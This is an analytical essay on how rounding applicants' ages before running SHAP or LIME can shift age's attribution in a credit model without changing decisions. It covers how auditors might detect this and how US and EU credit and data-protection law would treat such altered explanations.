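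After freezing the forest, Patel divided age into 3, 5 or 10 bins, using either equal widths or quantiles, which put roughly equal numbers of people in each bin, and replaced each exact age with the midpoint of its bin. With three bins, this changed recorded ages by 6.4 years on average under both schemes. Patel then used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the forest's predictions for the same 120 people, with exact ages and with each set of bins. Patel chose the settings, measures and thresholds before examining the final results, so the striking comparisons were not picked out afterwards.

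Both explainers make random choices. KernelSHAP sampled 1,500 of the 4,096 possible coalitions, and LIME generated 5,000 random variations on each person's row. A number called a seed determines these choices, so the attributions vary slightly from seed to seed. Patel ran each SHAP explanation with three seeds and each LIME explanation with five, then measured the seed-noise floor, which is the typical difference between runs that used exact ages. For the median person, age's attribution differed by 0.00036 between two SHAP runs and by 0.00226 between two LIME runs.

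If binning changes an attribution by less than the noise floor, someone comparing two separate runs could not tell the effect from chance. The effect may still be real, because Patel compared exact and binned ages using the same seed, which cancels some of the noise.

The SHAP floor probably leaves out variation from the choice of background data. Patel does not say whether the 40 background people changed between runs, but describes the seed as fixing the coalitions, and the tiny floor suggests that the people stayed the same. Suppose age's contribution had a standard deviation of 0.05 across the background people SHAP compares an applicant with. Attributions from two random samples of 40 would then typically differ by about 0.0075, some 20 times the floor. If that made-up 0.05 is roughly right, only the coarsest equal-width bins changed age's attribution by more than a new background sample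 would.

### How far the attribution of age moved

The table gives the median change in age's number, first as measured and then as a multiple of the explainer's own floor.

| Age bins | SHAP change | Multiple of floor | LIME change | Multiple of floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 equal-width | 0.0215 | 59 | 0.0073 | 3.2 |
| 5 equal-width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.0013 | 0.59 |
| 10 equal-width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
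| 3 quantile | 0.0062 | 17 | 0.0026 | 1.15 |
| 5 quantile | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.0022 | 0.99 |
| 10 quantile | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

SHAP exceeded its floor with all six sets of bins, and LIME with only two. One of LIME's two results is marginal, because the change with three quantile bins fell just below the floor when Patel expressed each coefficient as a share of the explanation's total size.

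The model's decisions changed much less often than its explanations:

| Age bins | Decisions changed | AUC | Large SHAP change, same decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 equal-width | 5.8% | 0.9097 | 94% |
| 5 equal-width | 1.7% | 0.9125 | 73% |
| 10 equal-width | 0.8% | 0.9133 | 52% |
| 3 quantile | 1.7% | 0.9121 | 90% |
| 5 quantile | 3.3% | 0.9125 | 85% |
| 10 quantile | 0.8% | 0.9134 | 45% |

Between one and seven of the 120 people received a different decision. A developer who checked only the AUC after binning would have seen almost no effect.

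"Large" in the last column means larger than 95% of the changes that come from rerunning SHAP, so even a small change can count as large. With ten quantile bins, 45% of people had a large change without a new decision, but the median change was less than a tenth of a percentage point of predicted probability. With three equal-width bins, the median was about two percentage points, or 5% of the total size of all the attributions. A change of that size might affect how someone reads one applicant's explanation, especially if age's attribution was already close to another feature's.

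Patel reports the size of these changes but not their direction. The experiment therefore confirms that binning changes age's attribution in a frozen model, but it doesn't show that binning usually makes age look less important, which is what a vendor would want.

The usual quality measures did not reveal the effect. SHAP's attributions added up to the model's score to within $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$, as they must. Patel also calculated LIME's local $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's scores near a person that LIME's linear formula captures. Its median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545, even with the three equal-width bins that moved LIME's age coefficient by more than three times its floor.

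### The order of the features hardly changed

Patel also compared the feature rankings before and after binning. The median Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, never fell below 0.979. For every set of bins, the median overlap was complete among the top one, top three and top five features. For LIME, two runs on exact ages agreed less, at 0.944, than exact-age and binned explanations that shared a seed.

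This null result matters as much as the changes in magnitude, because an auditor who asks which three features mattered most would typically get the same answer before and after binning. An auditor who uses the numbers to judge how much age mattered would be more easily misled.

The correlation is, however, a poor measure of whether one feature has moved. Suppose age drops $m$ places among Patel's 12 features, and each feature that it passes rises by one. The Spearman correlation is then

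$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(m^2+m)}{12\,(12^2-1)}$$

A drop of one place gives a correlation of 0.993, and a drop of two gives 0.979, the lowest median Patel found. Even a fall from first to fifth, as in the census record that Hwang and colleagues chose, would give 0.930. A vendor could hide age quite well without lowering the overall correlation much.

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, found a similar contrast when they trained 100 XGBoost models on Taiwanese credit-card data, changing only the seed. Agreement among the 100 rankings was 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the credit limit ranked first in 96 models. But one of the 79 features, a one-hot column for a repayment status, took 25 different ranks between 15th and 61st. Agreement at the top and bottom of the list kept the overall score high despite a lot of movement in the middle.

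Age's own rank is more informative. With three equal-width bins, it changed by at least one place for 80% of people under SHAP and 62% under LIME. The median change under SHAP was 1.5 places. With the other five sets of bins, the median change was zero.

If the median overlap is complete, at least half of the comparisons had the same top three features, but the rest may not have. Patel's claim that the top of the ranking never moves is therefore stronger than the published medians support. Patel does not report how often age left the top three, which would be the most useful figure for an auditor.

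### Why did age fall further in the earlier experiments?

Hwang and colleagues reported that age's rank changed by up to 20 places, and that age often fell three to five places when it had been first. The two experiments differ in many ways, and nobody has tested which differences are responsible.

| | Hwang and colleagues | Patel |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 2018 survey, Virginia | 1994 census extract |
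| Model | XGBoost | Random forest |
| Columns ranked | One-hot columns, apparently separately | One per feature |
| Score explained | Probably log-odds | Probability |
| Bin boundaries | Routine or searched | Routine |
| Bin representative | Median, in the census record | Midpoint |
| Results emphasised | Selected people, average ranks | Medians over 120 people |

The one-hot columns could explain the largest changes, because without them the list would have only 12 entries and nothing could move 20 places. Three of the same researchers later switched to one column per feature in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), where they also argue that one-hot columns can distort comparisons between attributions.

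Some of the gap also arises because Hwang and colleagues emphasised a hand-picked record and people for whom age initially ranked first, while Patel reported medians.

The 20-place change came from retrained models, whereas Patel's main experiment kept the model frozen. Patel also trained a second forest on quantile-binned ages and explained its predictions for 60 people. Age's share of the total attribution changed by about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the frozen forest with five quantile bins. Retraining may therefore add to the effect. But Patel doesn't report a second forest trained on exact ages, so ordinary variation between models could account for some of the difference.

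The kind of model may also matter. A random forest chooses each split from a random subset of the features, which can spread importance among related features, so age may have had less importance to lose in Patel's forest, though this is a guess.

The score scale makes the sizes hard to compare and could also change the features' ranks. Raising the log-odds from −4 to −3 increases a probability from 0.018 to 0.047, while raising them from −0.5 to 0.5 increases it from 0.38 to 0.62, so the same step changes the probability about eight times as much near the middle of the scale. SHAP averages over many combinations of features at different points on the scale, so log-odds and probabilities can rank the features differently.

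Searching for good bin boundaries helps an attacker, and Hwang and colleagues allowed their program 300 attempts. The search can help explain the average ranks in their attack experiments, but not the fall from first to fifth, because that record used 12 equal-width bins, or the 20-place change, which came from routine bins.

Patel did test one item in the table, the bin representative. With five equal-width bins, using the median instead of the midpoint increased the typical change in age's share of the total from 0.92 to 1.22 percentage points under SHAP, but reduced it from 0.26 to 0.05 under LIME. Patel does not report how this affected age's rank.

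The searched attack seems to have no published replication, on these data or any others. Running the search against Patel's frozen forest, with one column per feature, would separate the effect of the boundaries from that of the encoding.

### Steady magnitudes and unsteady rankings

Hwang, Lee and colleagues seem to have found the opposite of Patel's result. They kept the model and the person fixed and reran SHAP, each time with a new background sample of 100 people. The overall distance between two explanations almost never exceeded their reference level, but the top features often changed. On the Virginia income data, the top three differed by more than the reference level in up to 24% of comparisons between runs. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the figure reached 49%, and even the top feature differed in 43%. These results are for a neural network, the least stable of their models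 on this measure.

The disagreement about magnitudes is largely a matter of yardsticks. Patel compared changes with the tiny variation between SHAP runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues compared them with the distance between two random ways of dividing up the same total importance. For a dataset with eight features, their formula gives a minimum reference distance of about 0.12. Patel's largest median change in age's attribution, 0.0215, is less than a fifth of that, although it is 59 times the noise floor. (Their distance also counts changes in the other features.)

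The rankings may differ because a new background sample shifts the attributions of many features at once, so features of similar importance easily swap ranks, while binning age mainly changes the attribution of age. This explanation would fit both sets of results, but it has not been tested directly. Whether or not it is right, a changed rank between two SHAP runs is weak evidence of tampering unless the auditor used the same background sample both times.

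### Why did SHAP move more than LIME?

SHAP attributions and LIME coefficients have different units, so Patel compared them as shares of each explanation's total size. Binning changed age's share 3.0 to 14.1 times as much under SHAP as under LIME. LIME's results also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much from run to run as SHAP's, although the two explainers used different amounts of compute. Patel offers three possible reasons for the larger change under SHAP and says the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

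SHAP's attributions add up to the gap between the person's score and the average, so if binning changes that gap, at least one attribution has to change. LIME's formula includes a constant that can change with the score while the coefficient for age stays the same. Consistent with this, people whose scores changed more tended to have larger changes in SHAP's attribution for age, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.76. For LIME, the correlation was about 0.10.

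LIME may also smooth out the steps that binning creates. In Patel's main experiment, LIME fitted a straight line to a score that changed in steps. Suppose the score rises by 0.01 per year of age and the vendor uses ten-year bins. The score is then flat within each bin and jumps by 0.10 at each boundary, so its average slope across several bins is still about 0.01 per year. But if the vendor records a 22-year-old as 25 and the background average stays the same, the SHAP attribution changes by 0.03.

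*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) supports this account. It proves that a version of LIME for continuous features gives, on average, the same result as SmoothGrad, which averages a model's slope over random nearby points. Patel suggests testing the account by making LIME's neighbourhood narrower than a bin, so that it would have fewer steps to average over.

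Patel also suggests that LIME's greater noise masks an effect as large as SHAP's. This seems less convincing as an explanation of why LIME's measured differences were smaller, because random noise usually increases the absolute difference between two measurements. Noise does help explain why so few of LIME's changes exceeded its floor.

### LIME already bins age by default

Patel had to switch off LIME's default binning to run the comparison. This setting divides continuous features into quartiles, four bins that each hold about a quarter of the people. With it on, Patel would have been comparing ages binned by the vendor with ages already binned by LIME.

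Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe how this works for continuous features. To create a variation on an applicant, LIME picks one of the four bins at random for each feature, then draws a value from that bin. It sends the resulting row to the model, but for its own linear formula it records only whether each value fell in the applicant's bin. It gives more weight to rows that share more bins with the applicant. The explanation then has entries such as "age between 28 and 37" instead of "age". LIME's designers intended the bins to make explanations easier to read.

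When the weights are nearly equal, the coefficient for age has a simple form. With $p$ bins,

$$\beta_{\text{age}} \approx \frac{p}{p-1}\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{same age bin}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the average score over all the variations, and the other average covers only those in the applicant's age bin. Suppose the score rises by 0.01 per year and the average ages in the four bins are 25, 35, 45 and 60. Everyone in the youngest bin gets a coefficient of about −0.22, whether they are 22 or 29. With a background of the same average age, SHAP would give these two people −0.19 and −0.12.

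Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, apart from sampling noise, default LIME explanations depend only on which bins the applicant's feature values fall into. A small change in age therefore has no effect unless it crosses a bin boundary, where the explanation may change completely. KernelSHAP does not bin features, and not all versions of LIME do. The iml package leaves continuous features unbinned, and localModel chooses bins separately for each person.

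LIME's own binning is less deceptive than the vendor's because it scores ages from across the bin and labels the result as a range, so a reader can see that the explanation concerns a group of ages. The vendor's binning scores everyone in a bin at a single age. But if the vendor has already reduced the age column to two values, LIME can form at most two age groups.

LIME's default binning improves its fit in Patel's data, raising the median local $R^2$ to about 0.62, but it may do little for repeatability. On a credit dataset, *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) measured the stability of LIME's coefficients at 65% with binning and 63% without it.

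### Choosing between SHAP and LIME

LIME's smaller response does not make it safer for an audit, because an explainer should respond when a different recorded age changes the score. An explainer that gave everybody the same numbers would be stable but useless. Patel therefore recommends neither explainer.

A repeatable explanation can still depend on a questionable choice of background data. Hwang, Lee and colleagues found that summarising the background data with k-means clustering made SHAP much more consistent between runs. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features in 78% to 90% of those explanations differed by more than the reference level from those SHAP gave with the full background data.

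The answer also varies with the dataset. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) tested whether similar people received similar explanations from random forests. KernelSHAP was more stable than LIME on Adult, but LIME was more stable on German credit data. In artificial datasets, LIME tended to give too much importance to irrelevant features, so Ayad and colleagues advise against using it when such features are present.

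Patel's LIME results are of limited use to an auditor facing the binning attack, because LIME worked from exact ages in the main experiment but would receive only rounded ones in the attack. This difference matters for LIME. The largest gap Patel found between the two procedures, 0.016, was more than twice the largest median change in LIME's age coefficient, so LIME's response in the audit itself remains largely untested. Running LIME alongside SHAP would not reveal Ann's real age, since both explainers would receive 40.

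## What would such an explanation do under US credit law?

Ann's lender changed her explanation because it feared a lawsuit. US credit law may allow a lender to count a 30-year-old's age against her, but it would often be illegal to leave age out of the reasons given for refusing her. The lender could therefore break the law by changing the explanation, even if the refusal itself was lawful.

### Race as an input

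The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 originally prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and a few other grounds in 1976. The CFPB implements the Act through Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*), which defines discrimination as treating an applicant less favourably than others and forbids it in every aspect of a credit transaction.

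A lender may not consider race unless another law allows or requires it. The rule has no exception for features of low importance, so a model with a race column would break it however low SHAP ranked race. An examiner could find the violation from a list of the model's inputs. Merging White and Black applicants into one category wouldn't help the lender, because the column would still record race.

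The race experiments by Hwang and colleagues describe an unlikely form of discrimination for a US lender. A lender that wanted to discriminate by race would more likely use proxies for race, so the data would have no race column to regroup.

### When a lender may score age

Age is different because lenders may use it as a predictor in a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". To qualify, a system must meet four conditions. Its data must come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. Its purpose must be to judge creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests. The developer must validate it by accepted statistical methods, and it must be revalidated periodically.

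The law bars even a sound system from assigning a negative value to the age of anyone aged 62 or over. This means the system can't treat their age less favourably than the lender's experience justifies, or less favourably than that of the younger age group it favours most. The rule doesn't protect Ann, who is 30. If her lender's model meets the four conditions, it may give her a lower score than Bob because she is 30 and he is 40.

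Regulation B calls every other way of evaluating applicants a judgmental system, and an unvalidated machine-learning model would count as one. In such a system, the lender may consider age only to interpret other facts about the applicant. For example, the CFPB notes that a young applicant's short employment history may mean only that she has just entered the job market. The lender must assess this case by case, so a model that automatically deducted points for youth would almost certainly break the rule.

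A lender with an unsound model therefore has a reason to hide the model's use of age. The altered explanation wouldn't make the model sound, but an examiner who read it might decide that age mattered too little to investigate.

A lender whose model penalises older applicants also has a reason to hide its use of age, and an age band that includes people on both sides of 62 could hide the penalty. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to the scores of applicants aged 50 to 61, subtracts 0.10 from the scores of those 62 or older, and leaves younger applicants' scores unchanged. This is illegal because the oldest applicants do worse than the most favoured younger group. The average adjustment in the earlier background of six people aged 22 to 62 is zero, so age has an attribution of −0.10 for the 62-year-old.

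Now suppose the vendor records both the 54-year-old and the 62-year-old as 58, the median of their band. The model gives both the bonus, the average adjustment rises to about 0.03, and the 62-year-old's attribution becomes about +0.07. Her age now appears to have helped her, although it unlawfully hurt her. If her real score was 0.25, the altered score would be 0.45, still below a threshold of 0.50 and consistent with a refusal. An examiner should object to this band, because they can't tell whether the lender treats older applicants fairly from data that combine people of 54 and 62.

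### Ann's refusal notice

A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires it to give specific reasons or tell her that she can request them within 60 days. The statement of reasons must include the principal ones, and saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

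The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". It sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender might therefore list the four features that lowered her score most.

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the alteration could affect Ann's notice. The model has six features, and each year of age adds 0.01 to the score. The average age in the background data is 42 both before and after binning.

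| Feature | Attribution with age 30 | Attribution with age recorded as 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Credit history | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Existing debt | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Recent credit applications | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Length of employment | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Education | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Total, including a base value of 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

If the explanation used Ann's real age, the notice would list age, credit history, debt and recent applications. If it used the recorded age, the notice would list length of employment instead of age. Both totals are below 0.50, so both explanations are consistent with the refusal. But if Ann had been 42, she would have scored 0.51 and received the loan. Age is the only feature that, set to its average value, would have changed the decision by itself.

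Every reason in the altered notice is true, since her length of employment did lower her score. The notice is still a violation because it omits her age, and the commentary says a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender also cannot reply that it scored a 40-year-old, because the live model used 30 and Regulation B defines age as the number of full years since birth.

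The lender's best defence would be that different methods of choosing reasons can give different lists. Under the commentary, a lender may use either of two methods, or any other that produces substantially similar results. One of the two compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants. In a model that adds up separate contributions, this is the same as computing SHAP attributions with all applicants as the background, so age would come first for Ann.

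The other accepted method compares Ann with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. If their average age were 33, age would have lowered her score by only 0.03 relative to theirs, and might not be among the top four reasons even without rounding. A lender that actually used this method with exact ages could then lawfully omit age from the notice. A lender that rounded her age and happened to get the same list might also have a defence. But if age were a leading reason under both methods, the altered notice would be inaccurate.

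It is harder to say how a court would judge a model whose features interact, because such a model has no separate score for each factor. SHAP seems a natural way to extend the comparison with all applicants to such a model, but the commentary doesn't discuss SHAP or specify how close results must be to count as "substantially similar."

A feature that falls in rank can still appear in a refusal notice, because the notice lists only features that hurt the applicant. On the census record where age fell from first to fifth, the ranking used absolute size, so it included features that helped as well as those that hurt. If one of the four features above age had helped, age would still be among the top four reasons.

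An inaccurate notice breaks the rule even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Regulation B makes some allowance for inadvertent errors, which it defines as mechanical, electronic or clerical errors that the lender can show were unintentional and happened despite reasonable precautions. Deliberately choosing age bands to change the ranking wouldn't qualify. Courts also consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages under ECOA, so a log of the lender's search for suitable bands could be used to show intent and increase the damages.

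A lender with a sound model can avoid all this by writing "age" on the notice. It doesn't have to explain how or why age counted against Ann, and it may add that ECOA allows some scoring systems to consider age. If it hides age anyway, it is probably trying to avoid complaints or bad publicity.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew Circular 2022-03, which had said that using a complex algorithm didn't excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. Circular 2023-03 dealt with the CFPB's sample refusal forms, which satisfy the duty to give reasons if lenders use them properly. It said that a lender using artificial intelligence may not rely on the forms' checklist if the listed reasons don't accurately and specifically describe why it refused the applicant. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from Regulation B and its commentary, so Ann's lender would have it even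 without the circulars.

### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

Until July 2026, Regulation B also treated disparate impact as a possible violation of ECOA, under a standard called the "effects test". The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed the test. The CFPB published the rule on April 22, and it took effect on July 21.

The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" age, race and the other grounds, but doesn't refer to the effects of a lender's actions. The Fair Housing Act does, in the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", and the Supreme Court relied on that phrase in 2015 when it accepted disparate-impact claims under that Act. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report that said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and note that courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA. The CFPB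 replies that the text of the law matters more than the report, and that those courts hardly analysed the text.

Scoring a person's age would normally be disparate treatment, so the CFPB argues that the age rule's exception for sound scoring systems protects against that kind of claim. On this view, the exception doesn't imply that Congress also meant to prohibit neutral practices with unequal effects.

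The 2026 rule makes little difference to Ann, because her lender used her age directly. It matters more to someone whose lender removed the age column and relied on features correlated with age. Under the new commentary, using neutral features violates ECOA only if they act as proxies that the lender designed or applied intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

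Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington, D.C., on May 27. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they didn't ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect, and that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. The court may never rule on the merits, because the plaintiffs must show that they have standing, the right to bring the claim. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that they must show that the rule directly interfered with their core business activities. The Alliance lost a 2018 case over housing regulations because it lacked standing.

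The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations filed the second lawsuit on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side in the first case to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB. Neither lawsuit is about refusal notices or the age rule, so Ann's lender would have the same duties whoever won.

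### Do explanations now carry more weight?

Without the effects test, the CFPB can no longer find a violation of ECOA from a gap in approval rates alone. It needs evidence that the lender used a protected characteristic or deliberately chose a proxy for one. A large attribution for age is evidence of use, so a misleadingly small one would probably be more useful to a lender than before.

The list of inputs already shows whether a model receives age. An explanation also shows how much age affected a particular decision. That matters most for the notice a lender must send when it refuses credit, a duty the 2026 rule left unchanged. If the lender used a proxy, the CFPB has to show intent, and an email about why the lender chose a feature would be better evidence of that than the feature's SHAP value.

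Outcomes may also still serve as indirect evidence of disparate treatment. Industry groups asked the CFPB to state that statistical gaps alone could never prove disparate treatment. The agency declined, saying that courts were better placed to judge the evidence.

Federal agencies may also do less of the supervision in which explanations could matter. The law firm Cooley notes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) that the rule followed other moves by the Trump administration to curb fair-lending supervision and enforcement. Explanations could become a larger part of the evidence in each case while federal agencies pursued fewer cases. That larger role is an inference from the law and isn't based on reports of what examiners now do.

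Other laws limit what a lender could gain from a reassuring explanation. People can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under some state laws, and a lender can't rebut them by showing a low attribution. Banks therefore still have a reason to test their models for unequal effects, as several commenters told the CFPB. But the Fair Housing Act wouldn't help Ann, because it doesn't cover age discrimination. State law might help her, depending on the state.

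### Who could find Ann's real age?

Ann knows her own age, but she doesn't see what the lender gave the explainer. Her notice would contain four plausible reasons, and nothing in it would suggest that a fifth was missing. If she sued, her lawyers could use discovery, the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other, to request the live model, the original data and any records of how the lender chose its age bands. But they would first need grounds for a lawsuit, which the altered notice makes harder to find.

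A federal examiner can ask for a lender's model and the records behind its decisions without waiting for a complaint. The CFPB supervises some lenders, and other agencies are responsible for the rest. Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of credit applications, so an examiner could compare the age on Ann's application with the age in the explainer's data.

An agency with these powers may not use them. The administration tried in 2025 to halt the CFPB's funding. Berry (2026) reports in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* that a federal judge ruled this unlawful and unconstitutional in September 2026, after two other judges had reached similar decisions. The rulings help protect the agency's budget, but they don't require it to examine how lenders prepare data for explanations. State officials could investigate under their own laws, though their powers vary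 by state.

If an outside vendor supplied the model and its explanations, the lender would have good reason to check them. Regulation B allows a lender to buy a scoring system, but the system must be sound for that lender's applicants. The lender is also responsible for accurate refusal notices. A vendor that only sells software and takes no part in credit decisions probably doesn't count as a creditor. The lender could therefore break the law by trusting an explanation that the vendor had altered, even though Ann's real age was in the lender's files.

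## What would it do under European law?

If Ann had applied for her loan in Vienna, she would have had a right to an explanation of the lender's actual decision about her. Explaining a 40-year-old's score instead would not satisfy that right, though she would be unlikely to notice the switch. European authorities can demand the data that would reveal it, but many of the newer duties on AI systems don't apply until December 2027.

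The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk and classifies credit scoring as high-risk.

### The procedure "actually applied"

The GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. When a lender makes such a decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, that it does.

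The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When CK asked for the reasons, the agency said it had weighted certain facts about her equally. The information it sent her suggested her credit was very good. A Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

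The Court held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her personal data the agency had used. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the Vienna court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the data about CK had been different. If the agency's real profiling differed from the equal weighting it had described, it had to explain the real profiling.

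Ann's altered explanation fails this test. The lender applied its model to a 30-year-old, and the explanation describes what the model does with a 40-year-old. The Court does ask for plain language, and a lender can simplify after the calculation, for example by telling Ann that her youth counted heavily against her. The lender might defend age bands as a simplification too, but rounding her age before the calculation produces an explanation of a different score.

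The information CK received contradicted the refusal, but Ann's altered explanation agrees with hers, so it gives her no reason to complain.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed disclosures that might have helped someone in Ann's position. They included the formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and "the precise intervals within which the same value is attributed to different data", which are the model's bins. Ann's lender would have had to answer that its model has no age bins, which would contradict the bands in its explanation. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's explanation of her score.

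The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. The Vienna court had warned that companies could give false information if people had no way to verify it, but the ruling doesn't require an explanation to be one that its recipient can verify. Ann therefore has a right to a true explanation, but not necessarily to the evidence needed to verify it.

### What Ann can get and what an authority can get

The GDPR gives Ann some ways to check. She can ask for a copy of her personal data, which would include her real age. The Court of Justice also treated a credit profile as personal data that its subject can request. In the earlier example of a refusal notice, Ann's real score was 0.39, but the altered attributions added up to 0.49. If she had both figures, she could see that they didn't match. However, the lender can explain its decision in words, and a short list of reasons has no total to compare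 with the score.

She might also ask for the row of data the lender gave the explainer, arguing that a recorded age of 40 is personal data about her. That seems a good argument, but the court did not consider such a request in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. She would also need to suspect that the row existed.

A data protection authority has much more power. It can demand all the personal data and "all information necessary for the performance of its tasks". This would cover Ann's application and the data that the live model and the explainer each received. If the lender says some of this is a trade secret, it must still give it to the authority or a court, which then decides how much Ann may see. The Court of Justice ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

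An outside vendor may itself owe the explanation. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score when choosing whether to deal with the person. That is why Dun & Bradstreet, and not only the phone operator, had duties to CK. A vendor that calculates scores for lenders could have the same duties, but one that only sells software probably would not.

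As in the United States, a lender that used race would face legal trouble whatever its explanations showed. The GDPR generally forbids automated decisions based on racial or ethnic origin, with narrow exceptions such as explicit consent. It doesn't give age this special protection.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives people a similar right against the deployer, the organisation that uses a high-risk system. If a decision significantly affects someone in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". In the refusal-notice example, age lowered Ann's score more than any other feature, so an explanation that ranked age near the bottom would misstate the main elements.

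This right reaches decisions that the GDPR might not. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) argue in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, that the right covers any use of a system's output that could substantially influence the decision. It could therefore help Ann if a loan officer had relied on the model's score to make the final decision. They also argue that a deployer can't escape the duty to explain just by saying it used a high-risk system for a minor task, because it could then avoid the duty whenever it liked. The same reasoning seems to apply to a deployer that chooses a misleading input for the explanation.

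BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer organisations, argues that the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should also apply to Article 86. Article 86 and the GDPR provision in that case both require something "meaningful", and both exist so that people can use their other rights. The argument is persuasive, though the ruling interprets only the GDPR. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so Ann would rely on the GDPR for a fully automated refusal.

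BEUC wants people to request an explanation first and then complain to an authority if the explanation suggests a violation. This could work well against an honest but careless lender. The binning attack would stop it at the first step, because Ann's explanation would suggest that age hardly mattered.

### What the vendor must record and disclose

The AI Act puts most duties on the provider, the organisation that develops the system. Article 13 requires the system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and to come with correct and complete instructions. A vendor could comply without offering SHAP or any similar tool. But if it sold a lender an explanation tool that secretly rounded ages, the lender would misinterpret the model's output, and the vendor would have failed in its duty of transparency. Article 13 has less effect when the lender builds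 its own model, because the lender is then both provider and deployer, and the duty is not owed to Ann, who is neither.

Article 10 comes closest to mentioning binning. It requires suitable practices for "data-preparation processing operations", and its examples include cleaning, labelling and aggregation. Grouping ages into bands is arguably a form of aggregation. However, the article covers only training, validation and test data. In the attack, those data keep the exact ages, and the vendor changes only the copy it gives to the explainer. The vendor might therefore not have to account for its bins under Article 10, although a lender that openly trains on age bands would have to.

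Article 10 also requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets them process racial data for this purpose if no other party can access them. A vendor might use this condition as an excuse to give an outside auditor merged race categories. The excuse is weak because merged categories still record race. It doesn't work at all for age, which the GDPR does not list as a special category of data.

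Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation that describes the system's general logic, its main design choices, its training data and "the relevance of the different parameters". "Parameters" might mean the model's inputs or its internal settings. If it means the inputs, a vendor could include a table of SHAP importances here, and a table based on rounded ages would be false for a model that uses exact ones. Accurate documentation would also expose the attack, because it would state that the model takes exact ages, and anyone who compared that statement with an audit file of age bands would see the difference.

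Ann has no right to see this documentation. Authorities can read it, as can outside assessors for some systems. But the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance, so the file may go unread outside the company unless an authority asks for it. Smaller companies can submit a simplified version on a form that the European Commission has to design, so how much they record about data preparation will depend on that form.

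Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. For a bank's credit model, this authority is normally the financial supervisor. It can also obtain the source code if it needs the code to check compliance and tests based on the data and documentation have not been enough. It probably wouldn't need the code to detect the binning attack, because the training data would contain exact ages. The code might not help, since a vendor could round the ages with a separate script outside the system.

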